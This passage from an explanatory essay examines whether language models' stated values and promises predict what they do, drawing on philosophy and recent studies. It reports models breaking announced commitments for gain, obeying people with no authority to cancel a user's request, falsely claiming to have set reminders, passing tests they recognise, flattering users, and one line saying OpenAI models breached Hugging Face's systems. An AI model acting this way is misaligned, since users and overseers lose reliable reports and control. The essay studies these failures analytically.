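$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

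Here $n$ is the number of values and $d$ is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its ranking of values in the abstract had a correlation of about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and those answers were left out of the ranking. With 16 values, this means that the typical gap between a value's places in the two rankings fell from about six to between three and four. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

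The rise makes sense if a forced answer between two values that a model ranks about equally is mostly noise, since leaving out such answers keeps the comparisons on which the model has a definite view. The correlation fell because many models answered "depends" to so many dilemmas that too few definite choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero in that case doesn't show that a model acts against its values.

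The most relevant version depends on what the model will be doing. A chatbot can often answer "it depends", and in many dilemmas it should. An agent that has found a customer's private data in a file must either send the file or not, so forced choices are closer to its situation, unless it can stop and ask someone. For such an agent, Llama's 0.7 would be the more useful figure, since it measures how closely the values the model volunteers match the choices it has to make. Even with a correlation of 0.7, individual decisions can often differ from what those values would predict.

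### How bad a mistake would be

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied values in medical decisions, where values can be stated as numbers. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in young children. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of the condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they estimated how heavily the model seemed to penalize a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

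Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of diabetes. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 3 and a deferral 0.7, the average cost of each action is:

- diagnosing diabetes: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- ruling it out: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6
- deferring: 0.7

The model should therefore rule diabetes out. But if it rates the harm of a missed illness at 10, ruling diabetes out would cause an average harm of 2, and the model should defer. Ruling diabetes out anyway would be inconsistent with its stated values. The models tended to err in this direction, rating missed illnesses as worse, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied.

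The table shows how often each model's decisions were the best ones according to three sets of costs.

| Model | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs it stated in general | Costs it stated for the particular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

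The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than choosing one of the three actions at random, which would be right a third of the time. Llama's stated costs predicted its decisions almost as well as the inferred costs did, but mainly because the inferred costs predicted them poorly.

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the model's decisions. In some tasks the models also deferred almost every time, and a rule of nearly always deferring will match such decisions without revealing much about how the model weighs one mistake against another. Predictions about new instructions provide better evidence for the inferred costs. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much this would improve the models' decisions, judged by those costs. The predictions correlated with the actual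 improvements at 0.56, so they were informative but rough.

The models didn't reliably adopt the costs they were given. They usually adjusted in the right direction, but often by too much or too little. GPT-5 adjusted in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Why probabilities are a better guide than values

The contrast between facts and values is clearest in the two medical studies, which both asked models, including recent OpenAI models, for probabilities and decisions about patients. In Smolin and Wilder's study, a capable model's stated probability of an illness predicted its recommendations, but in Yamin and colleagues' study, a model's statement of how bad it would be to miss an illness predicted its decisions poorly.

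One likely reason is that a probability can be checked against a fact. The patient either has kidney disease or doesn't, and much of a model's training rewards correct answers to such questions. The same information about the patient also supports both the estimate and the decision. No comparable fact determines whether a missed illness is three or ten times as bad as a false alarm. A model can make thousands of decisions that imply a figure of three without that figure appearing anywhere in its training or reasoning. When someone asks for the figure, the model may give the one people would expect from a careful doctor.

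Differences between models explain some of the other results. Gu and colleagues tested models from early 2025, and Freedman and Toni used small ones, while Smolin and Wilder got their best results from GPT-5.6. Newer models also held out longer in Sokol and colleagues' tests. Greater capability seems to help less with values. Mahajan and colleagues found that more capable models' stated values were closer to their choices (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models) when the models could decline to compare two values in the abstract. When the models had to choose one every time, there was no clear relationship. Even with high reasoning, GPT-5's stated costs fitted only 58% of its decisions.

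On factual questions, the evidence supports using a capable model's stated probability to predict its advice on the same question, provided that nobody has spent the conversation trying to persuade it to change its answer. If the assistant tells the novelist that a literary agent has a 20% chance of taking her book, its advice on whether to submit it will probably fit that figure. What a model says about its values supports at most a rough expectation of what it will do. If the assistant says that it cares more about candour than kindness, she will learn more from giving it several chapters of different quality and seeing where it stops being candid than from that statement.

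Reminding a model of what it has said works better for probabilities than for values. When Yamin and colleagues included a model's own probability in the prompt asking for a decision, the share of its decisions that fitted a single set of costs rose to between 85% and 100%, though the costs themselves changed and the models became less inclined to defer. Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of the 16 values in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. A model can use a probability directly in a decision, but a ranking that puts truthfulness above privacy doesn't specify how much privacy to give up for a little more truth.

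## Whether a model can make a commitment and keep it

A promise gives a particular person a reason to count on a particular act, whereas a statement about values only describes what a model cares about in general. Philosophers and computer scientists have given three accounts of what it takes to make such a commitment.

### Three accounts of commitment

Suppose a man mentions a dentist's appointment to a chat assistant, and it replies, "I will remind you tomorrow." The assistant has no memory between conversations, and no software will start it the next day.

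Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, argues that we can treat marks as a message only if we suppose that a being with certain intentions produced them. If archaeologists learned that water had worn the Mayan hieroglyphs into the stone, they would stop trying to decipher them. A promise creates an obligation because the rules of promising make it count as taking one on, just as the rules of football make carrying the ball over the goal line count as six points. Sacramento State's teaching summary, *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, lists the rules for promising. The speaker must be talking about her own future act, which the hearer wants and which she wouldn't obviously do anyway. She must intend to do it, and her words count as taking on an obligation.

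Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, cite Searle for a further condition, that the speaker is able to perform the act. Mendoza points out in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that a sincere speaker may not meet this condition. A woman can sincerely promise to be at a wedding without knowing that the trains have stopped. If the assistant has intentions, its promise is defective for the same reason, since it won't be running in the morning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in her sleep has promised nothing, and the same is true of the assistant if it has no intentions.

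Michael Bratman's account concerns what the speaker goes on to do. An intention leads a person to look for a means, rule out conflicting plans, and try again if the first attempt fails. A woman who intends to be at the dentist's at nine looks up the bus, turns down a nine o'clock meeting, and takes a taxi if the bus doesn't come. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned this into a formal theory by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Agent Communications Vault's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* summarises the conditions: the agent has achieved the goal, knows it to be impossible, or no longer has a reason to pursue it. The assistant's goal, if it had one, ends because nothing that could hold it is still running, which is not one of these conditions, so on this account the assistant has no commitment overnight.

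The third account treats a commitment as a relation between people rather than a state inside one of them. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping in which, as Milco explains in *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, we keep track of what others have said and done and object when the two don't fit. The computer scientist Munindar Singh developed a related idea for software agents in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999). In a social commitment, a debtor owes a creditor an action once some condition holds, unless someone with the right to do so releases the debtor. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008), Singh distinguishes this practical kind from a dialectical commitment, which is taking a position on a matter of fact.

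Singh's scheme doesn't mention memory or intention, so under it the assistant takes on a commitment as soon as it speaks and breaks it the next day by doing nothing. But the man also needs a debtor who can answer his complaint. Brandom's account and Keshet's commitment-bearing agency both require this more clearly than Singh's scheme does.

The accounts still differ if we give the assistant a scheduler and it sets a timed task as it speaks. The assistant can now do what it said, and the man will get what it owes him. But if the notification fails to send, the system won't detect the failure and try another way unless a developer has built that in, so the persistence Bratman describes is mostly missing.

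"I will never flatter you" is, on any account, harder to keep than a promise to send a reminder. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, distinguishes commitments to achieve something from commitments to keep something true. One act fulfils the promise to send a reminder. The assistant can't leave its promise to the novelist to a scheduler, because that promise has to guide its response every time she shares a chapter.

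### Whether the words mean anything

These accounts assume that the assistant's sentence means something. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that it doesn't, because words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning and language models have no such intentions.

They support their first premise with an example of ambiguity. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she had in mind determines whether she has mentioned an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if everyone listening assumes the other. They then extend the point to whole languages. Any string of letters could belong to endless possible languages, so only the speaker's intentions settle which one she is using. These intentions can be implicit, and she needn't be able to put them into words.

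To support the second premise, they point out that a model receives numbers standing for tokens, and that "bat" gets the same number whichever sense the writer meant. The same kind of network can process protein sequences, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. They argue that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence.

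The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Later layers combine each token's numbers with those of the tokens around it, so the model ends up in different internal states for a bat in a cricket match and a bat in a cave. This removes one reason to think the model couldn't intend either meaning, though it doesn't show that it does.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, challenge the first premise more directly by arguing that words can have meaning without a speaker who means them. If a page blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies still mean what the original meant. A language model also produces new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald think these can inherit meaning in two ways. The individual words trace back to people who used them, and the way the model combines them depends on whether its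 training text was intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany meaning. If English words had meant something different but the patterns had been the same, a model would have learned the same weights. But a photocopier would also have made the same marks, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. They can still say that a copier preserves a whole text while a model recombines pieces of many, so the dispute is over how much recombination words can go through before they lose their inherited meaning.

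Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder problem for their own proposal. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was active in the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him. They consider whether the reference could come from the people who built the model, rated its answers, prompted it or read its output, and find difficulties with each. There is no puzzle if the model itself intended to refer to Robespierre, and they take this as some evidence that models have intentions in the interpretationist sense.

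Inherited meaning is not enough to make a promise. A photocopied IOU still states who owes what, but the photocopier owes nothing. Lederman and Mahowald discuss only names, but the words "I" and "you" add a difficulty. On a photocopied letter, "I" still refers to whoever wrote the letter, and nobody who wrote the training text was talking about this assistant or the man with the dentist's appointment. Copying alone therefore doesn't explain how "I will remind you tomorrow" could be about the two of them.

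### Promises in a game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that chatbot output is literally meaningless but denies that its users are confused. On this view, they are playing a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience imagines a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text leads us to imagine a character who has said something.

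Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist. When his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it, he thought she was deluded. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play. If she had really believed she was among the first people to meet an artificial mind, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

People can learn facts from such a game when the prop's output reliably depends on those facts. We treat a pocket calculator as if it were answering our questions, and its answers are useful because its workings reliably match arithmetic, whereas a Ouija board's workings don't reliably match anything we want to know.

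On this account, a fictional character has promised to remind the man about his dentist's appointment. He could predict a reminder from the promise if the system's promises reliably preceded reminders, but here they don't. The promise also gives him no real claim to a reminder, just as a theatregoer can't collect a debt that one character owes another. And he may not be treating the exchange as make-believe. Someone who puts his diary away because he thinks the assistant has arranged a reminder believes something false about the real world. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded in this way, and promises of practical help seem especially likely to have that effect.

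### Claims that nobody stands behind

Milco's objection to chatbots is about accountability. A person could drop out of Brandom's game by refusing to treat anything she said as binding, by lacking a stable enough identity, or by forgetting each commitment as soon as she made it. Milco compares language models to the person whose identity isn't stable enough, who insists that she is making commitments but can't answer for them. Their text resembles early AI-generated pictures of hands, in which each finger looked right but there were too many fingers.

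The practical danger is what Milco calls "commitment laundering". An analyst has a model write a report, checks it carefully and finds it sound. After twenty good reports she checks less, and her colleagues rely on the twenty-first because her name is on it. That report circulates as if someone had considered each claim and would defend it, when nobody has. Her growing trust would make more sense with a junior employee, because he would remember her corrections, whereas Milco writes that a model starts each day with no memory of the last.

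That last claim is too strong for assistants with memory features, which can carry corrections forward. Evidence that training produces a recognisable character also counts against the charge that models have no stable identity. But the argument about laundering doesn't depend on either claim. If the analyst signed the report without reading it, her colleagues would be left with unchecked claims even if the model had a perfect memory. She can fix this now by reading the report and taking on its claims as her own.

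### How a promise can work within a conversation

A written promise can affect what a model does even if the model has no lasting goals. The following explanation is an inference from how language models work, not an experimental result.

1. The model writes "I will never flatter you", and the sentence joins the context that shapes every later token.
2. In human writing, people who make a promise usually keep it or explain why they haven't. Post-training also rewards replies that fit what the conversation has established. Sober comments on the next chapter therefore become more likely.
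3. Other text in the context can pull the opposite way, such as a message about how much the book means to the novelist. So can an earlier lapse, since a model that has already gushed once now has gushing in its context.
4. When the conversation ends, so does the promise's effect, unless memory or training carries it over.

We can express the promise's influence as a number $k$:

$$\frac{P(\text{sober} \mid c, m)}{P(\text{gushing} \mid c, m)} = k \times \frac{P(\text{sober} \mid c)}{P(\text{gushing} \mid c)}$$

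Here $m$ is the promise and $c$ is the rest of the context. Suppose that without a promise, 70% of replies would be sober and 30% gushing. If $k$ is 6, the promise raises the odds of a sober reply from 7:3 to 14:1, so 93% of replies are sober. If the novelist's message about her hopes then divides the odds by 10, the figure falls to 58%. That is a poor record for a promise, but with the same message and no promise, only 19% of replies would be sober.

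Researchers could measure $k$ by running many copies of the same conversation in four versions:

- The assistant makes the promise.
- The conversation is the same, but without the promise.
- The novelist says that she dislikes flattery, and the assistant promises nothing.
- The assistant makes the promise, and the novelist later releases it.

If the first and third versions give the same results, the promise works only as a reminder of what she wants. If the promise has an effect beyond reminding, and that effect disappears when she releases the assistant from it, the model is treating it more like a promise. The explanation also predicts that $k$ will be 1 in a new conversation with nothing carried over. If a promise still had an effect there, part of the explanation would be wrong.

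### Promises that a system cannot deliver

Tang and colleagues studied what they call empty promises, which nothing in the system could carry out after the current reply. The system may have no means of doing the act ("I'll email you the summary"), may not be running when the act is due, or may be promising something on behalf of a person it can't instruct ("A colleague will call you back"). Anyone who knows what tools the assistant has can spot such a promise immediately.

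Researchers gave models 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries or remembering something for next time. Each model answered with no tools, with basic tools such as a clock, and with the basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to staff. With no tools and no information about their situation, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies. Most of these failures were promises the models couldn't keep, but 8.7% of replies claimed that the assistant had already done something, such as setting a reminder. In another 41.2% of replies, the models correctly explained that they couldn't do what the user asked.

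The overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests. Models failed on 51.7% of the requests built from the researchers' templates, which made up about half the total, compared with 26.2% of those taken from voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators considered acceptable. If none of the disputed replies were failures, the overall rate would still be at least 31.5%.

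A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions, and none of its replies contained a false claim to have done something. The study also used it to judge all replies, including its own, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The researchers tried three remedies on the open models. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
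|---|---|---|---|
| State what the system can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add rules against promising anything not yet arranged | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

When the models had no tools, giving them a few facts removed nearly half of the failures, so many of their empty promises seem to resemble the wedding guest's, because the model lacked information about what it could do. The same facts didn't help when a scheduler was available, because the model also had to use it. Rewriting the replies made them honest by removing the promise, but it didn't make the model use the scheduler, so the man with the dentist's appointment would still have to set his own alarm.

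### Who can release a model from a promise

Someone may tell an assistant not to keep a promise that it is able to keep. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets this problem in a company chat channel. Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Later, someone cancels the request. On Singh's account, whether this releases the assistant depends on whether that person has standing over the promise. Alice has standing, and so does anyone she names or the company's policy authorises. Outranking Alice does not by itself give her manager standing.

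The researchers wrote the promise themselves and placed it in the assistant's part of the conversation, so every model started with the same words. They created 1,440 episodes, varying who cancelled, how, and how much other chat came before the agenda was ready, and reported results on 1,080 of them. The table shows how often six models made each error when there was no company policy on who could cancel.

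| Model | Acted after Alice directly cancelled | Dropped the promise, without asking her, when a colleague or a bot cancelled or hinted | Dropped it when nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

Some figures in the last column come from one type of task in which Alice forgot to supply the text of an announcement, and several models reasonably asked for it. Llama's other errors are mostly forgetfulness, since it dropped the promise about as often when nobody had cancelled.

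Qwen3.5-9B typically told Alice that it wouldn't book the room, then booked it when the agenda was ready. This is persistence of a kind, but neither Cohen and Levesque nor Singh would count it as keeping a commitment, because the reason for acting had gone and Alice had released the model from its promise. The larger Qwen model kept to her cancellation but also obeyed people who had no right to cancel, dropping the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague directly told it to. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in at least two thirds of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

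One result fits the explanation of how promises work within a conversation. The researchers added a note to every turn saying that the assistant had an open commitment to Alice. When Alice or someone she had named cancelled the commitment, Gemma went ahead anyway in 74% of runs, up from 53% without the note, and Luna in 37%, up from 21%. Qwen3.5-9B showed no such rise. Repeating the promise seems to have made Gemma and Luna more likely to act on it even when it no longer applied. When the note also recorded the cancellation, Gemma's figure fell to 32% and Luna's to 3%.

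A long stretch of other chat had no consistent effect by itself. It made Llama far more likely to drop the promise but made Gemma and Luna less likely to, perhaps because they had also lost track of the cancellation. Every episode included a promise, so we can't tell from this study how strongly the promise itself influenced the models.

Wei and colleagues also let the models keep their own record of promises. In most models, this nearly eliminated the error of acting on a cancelled promise. Without a policy, however, the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel, in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs. Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both the record and a one-paragraph policy, compared with 49% when it had only the policy. A system can therefore come much closer to keeping commitments in Singh's sense without changing the model's weights.

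### Breaking a promise for gain

Alice's assistant had nothing to gain by letting her down. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a reason to break their word. The models played six games in which each player announces a move and then secretly chooses one. In one game, three players have five tokens each and can put them into a pool, which grows by half before everyone gets an equal share. If all three contribute everything, as announced, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one secretly keeps its five instead, it ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

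Models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases on average. They departed from it 72.9% of the time when they could gain without reducing the group's total welfare, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

The first kind of breach can do harm when several players commit it at once. In another game, anyone who volunteers gets nothing, while anyone who doesn't gets $1 as long as somebody else volunteers. If three players have all announced that they will volunteer, one can back out without hurting the others. But if all three back out for this reason, nobody volunteers and each loses $5.

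To interpret the overall rate, we need to know how often a model would break its word if it ignored its announcements completely. Three of the games offer two moves and three offer six. If every announcement comes up equally often, such a model would match its announcement by chance half the time in the first group and one time in six in the second, so it would break its word in 66.7% of cases across the six games. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7% with three, four and five players. The average of 56.6% suggests that the announcements had some influence on the models' moves, but not much. Qwen3-30B was the clear exception, at 29.4%.

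Another model graded the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most explanations showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that models usually pursue the payoff without reflection or intent to deceive. The prompt may have contributed, since it told models to maximise their own payout and asked for only brief reasoning.

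The researchers also assigned the announcements, telling each model what it had "publicly announced". They argue that a model that abandons a promise someone else wrote for it would probably abandon its own too. Such a model is at least as likely to keep its own promise, because people feel less bound by promises that others make for them, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to do the same. Researchers could test this by having the model write its own promise to a partner who then relies on it, and comparing its move with the one it makes in the same game when it has promised nothing.

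## What each view implies for trust

A promise can be useful even if it only makes the promised act more likely. But people usually expect more than that, and they feel entitled to complain when someone breaks a promise. Philosophers explain this by distinguishing reliance from trust.

### Relying and trusting

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting someone from relying on their habits. To trust someone, in her account, is to accept that they could harm us through ill will or indifference, while not expecting them to. She illustrates the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will.

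People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there. They can still rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, or on criminals' fear of the new security guards, but Baier doesn't count either as trust.

Philosophers after Baier often treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* traces this habit to a misreading of her remark that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". A man who forgets to feed his neighbour's cat has let her down, but few people would say that he betrayed her. So when we ask whether we can trust a chatbot, it would be enough if it could let us down in a way that a clock can't. Requiring that it be capable of betrayal is too strict.

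### Can we trust something that cannot betray us?

The philosopher Karen Jones thinks we can trust only things that have wills, since nothing else can have good will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she interprets "will" broadly enough to include companies and government bodies, and she allows for artificial agents. On Jones's account, whether the novelist can trust her assistant depends on whether it is an agent. If it isn't, the novelist can still trust or distrust the company that runs it.

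Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust we can have in things that aren't agents. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped asking whether it will hold, and a man who trusts his online calendar goes to whatever it lists. A 2021 essay in the New Statesman explains that this attitude is both efficient and dangerous because whatever we trust this way feeds directly into our decisions, almost as our own memory does. That may be why people speak of betrayal when an object or their own hands fail them.

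The novelist trusts her assistant in this sense once she stops showing her chapters to anyone else. Many people seem to have the same attitude. In Wits University's *Trust*, the psychologist Sumaya Laher says that people see chatbots as a source of accurate, objective information, more reliable than a friend's support. Trust in Nguyen's sense may or may not be wise, since a climber can also stop worrying about a frayed rope.

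*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a standard that the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer for when an artefact deserves trust. In their view, something is trustworthy if it tends to meet its obligations, and even a tool has obligations of a kind, because it has functions to perform. An artefact's design function is the job its maker intended, and its etiological function is roughly the effect that explains why people kept or copied it. These two functions could conflict in a chatbot. Suppose a developer intended an assistant to give honest comments, but training strengthened whichever habits pleased the raters. Flattery would then go against the assistant's design function and arguably fulfil its etiological one. We would need to know which function takes priority before we could call the assistant trustworthy.

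*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) adds that if we reserve trust for agents, we also limit our ability to distrust things that aren't agents. A nurse who says she distrusts a diagnostic program is making a sensible point, though "I don't think it's reliable" might work almost as well.

*Honesty and Its Limits* argues that honesty is connected with trust, because we resent a lie but not an alarm clock's failure to go off. A company that calls its assistant honest is therefore treating it as something people could trust or distrust. If the company wants to argue that the assistant is safe because it is only a tool, it needs to describe it in other terms, such as accuracy.

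Nguyen's account of trust and Simion and Kelp's both make good sense of how people talk about trusting ropes, calendars and programs. But trusting a chatbot in either sense, by no longer checking it or by expecting it to do its job, doesn't give the user anyone to complain to when it fails. A promise is supposed to give the user someone to complain to, and the main views of language models disagree about who that would be.

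### The same promise on three views

Suppose a novelist asks a language model for honest comments and it replies, "I will never flatter you." If language models are not agents, this reply is a sample of the system's output, which shows what the system tends to write in response to such requests. It might also be a promise by the company, if the company has done something to adopt it. Advertising "honest feedback on your writing" would go some way toward adopting it.

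For people who think behaviour is enough for having beliefs and goals, the sentence is evidence of a disposition, but only as good as the system's record. If the assistant has criticised 38 of the last 40 weak chapters it was shown, the novelist can learn more from that than from anything it says about itself. It also matters how accurate similar statements have been, and models' statements about their values have been an unreliable guide to their decisions.

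This view also allows the assistant to have good will. If the best explanation of its behaviour is that it wants the novelist to do well, an interpretationist can say that it wishes her well, and she can trust it in Baier's sense. But that trust might still be misplaced. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He may mean well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents never left the walls in his care. An assistant that praises a weak chapter to cheer the novelist up makes a similar mistake, because she asked it to help with her book, not to manage her mood.

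If the speaker is a character, the sentence is the word of someone who may not be there next time. The novelist then needs to know how well this character keeps its word and how often it appears. Suppose, for illustration, that a candid character appears in 80% of conversations and avoids flattery in 95% of them, while whatever appears in the other 20% avoids it only 30% of the time. Overall, the assistant will avoid flattery in

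$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.82$$

or 82% of conversations. Making the candid character even more candid could raise this to 86% at most. Making it appear every time would raise it to 95%.

The views also lead to different advice when circumstances change.

| View | The novelist opens a new conversation | The developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not an agent | Any promise by the company still stands | Any promise by the company still stands |
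| Behaviour is enough | The record still applies if the model has the same instructions and settings | The old record is weak evidence, so she should test the new model |
| The speaker is a character | The promise is worth something if the same character returns | A similar character may appear, but philosophers disagree about whether it is the same one |

### How much a promise tells us

Whatever made the promise, we can ask how much it should change our expectations. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 80% of assistants would comply with a request never to flatter and 20% would not. When asked, 95% of the compliers say that they will comply, but so do 90% of the non-compliers. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an assistant will comply, given that it says so:

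$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.76}{0.94} \approx 0.81$$

The promise raises the estimated chance of compliance from 80% to about 81%, since 94 out of 100 assistants make the promise and 76 of those keep it. A refusal would change the estimate more, lowering it to 67%, since four of the six assistants that don't make the promise would comply anyway.

A promise is informative to the extent that compliers make it more often than non-compliers do. Here 95% of compliers and 90% of non-compliers make it, so it is weak evidence of compliance. If only 20% of the non-compliers made the promise, it would raise the chance of compliance to 95%. Asking the same assistant again won't provide that much evidence, because one that promises falsely the first time will probably do so the fifth time as well. Training that rewards reassuring answers makes promises less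 informative, because it leads both groups to promise. It would help if developers penalised models in training for false statements about their own future behaviour.

Watching what an assistant does can tell us much more. Suppose that compliers never flatter in a test, and that non-compliers have an even chance of getting through each test without flattering. If we ignore the promise and give an assistant three tests, the chance that one that passes all three is a complier is

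$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.5^3} \approx 0.97$$

But if models that don't keep the commitment can recognise a test and pass it 95% of the time, three passes raise the chance that a model keeps it only to 82%. The tests therefore need to look like ordinary use. For example, the novelist could submit a weak chapter as if she were proud of it, without mentioning flattery.

Asking a model for a promise may be useful even if the promise provides almost no evidence of how the model will behave, because having the promise in the context can change what the model writes next.

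### Words backed by a life

According to one argument, a person's words are normally worth trusting because of the life behind them, and language models have no such life. When a hospice nurse with thirty years of experience tells a frightened man how to sit with his dying father, he can compare her advice with what he has seen her do and what others say about her. She also couldn't turn callous tomorrow without going against everything she has built. A book can have the same backing. Marcus Aurelius drew on a single life to write his *Meditations*, and readers can sense what that life did and didn't qualify him to write about.

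A language model draws on the writing of many people, and no single life limits what it will say next. Its advice may be as wise as a nurse's, but we can't check it against the adviser's conduct. Over the years, friends and teachers also learn which of our goals are real and which are excuses, and the relationship changes them as well as us. On this argument, we know how to trust consistency earned over a lifetime, and a model has none.

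The probability example supports part of this view. The nurse's history is evidence of care because an uncaring person would find it very hard to act that way for thirty years, whereas almost any assistant can write a caring sentence.

The argument is much weaker as a general account of trust. Baier points out that we ask strangers for directions in foreign cities and trust pilots and doctors with our safety, usually without knowing how any of them live. We can trust the pilots and doctors partly because other people have trained and examined them. A long record can also mislead. A financial adviser may be honest for decades and then steal from clients who never checked his figures because they had known him for so long. Consistency also isn't the same as good character, since a person can be reliably cruel and a model can reliably flatter.

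Models also have track records of a kind. A developer can test a model in a thousand difficult conversations in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a nurse, although the results may not apply to the next version. It also seems too strong to say that a model has no principles to go against, given that some coding agents resist pressure to compromise security or privacy. A closer relationship doesn't always improve a chatbot's advice. In one sycophancy experiment, giving models a profile of the user made them agree more often when they should have corrected her.

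The argument is most persuasive about what a speaker has to lose. If the nurse turned callous, she would lose her friends, her job and probably her self-respect. It is hard to identify anything an assistant loses when it breaks its word, though someone else may lose something if the law holds them responsible.

### What doesn't follow from "only a statistical machine"

People sometimes conclude that a language model's words mean nothing because it is only a statistical machine. If they are talking about linguistic meaning, they need a further argument, such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. If they mean that we can't learn anything from the words, the conclusion is false. A weather model is also a statistical machine, and its forecast of a 90% chance of rain is a good reason to take an umbrella. Conversely, the promise in the probability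 example may be meaningful, but we can learn almost nothing from it about which assistants will keep it.

A statistical machine can do damage without wanting anything, so those who conclude that its lack of desires makes it harmless are mistaken. An assistant that pays invoices can send money to a fraudster because a convincing email made "approved" the most likely next word. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems, and companies at risk of similar breaches need protection whichever account of the models' goals is correct.

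A system that has no lasting goals and keeps no records is unlikely to pursue a secret plan across many conversations. It can still cause harm by making mistakes, copying bad behaviour from its training text, or helping someone carry out a harmful plan.

Companies have concluded that they are not responsible for what their chatbots write. Courts have had several chances to consider this conclusion.

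### Who answers when the chatbot is wrong

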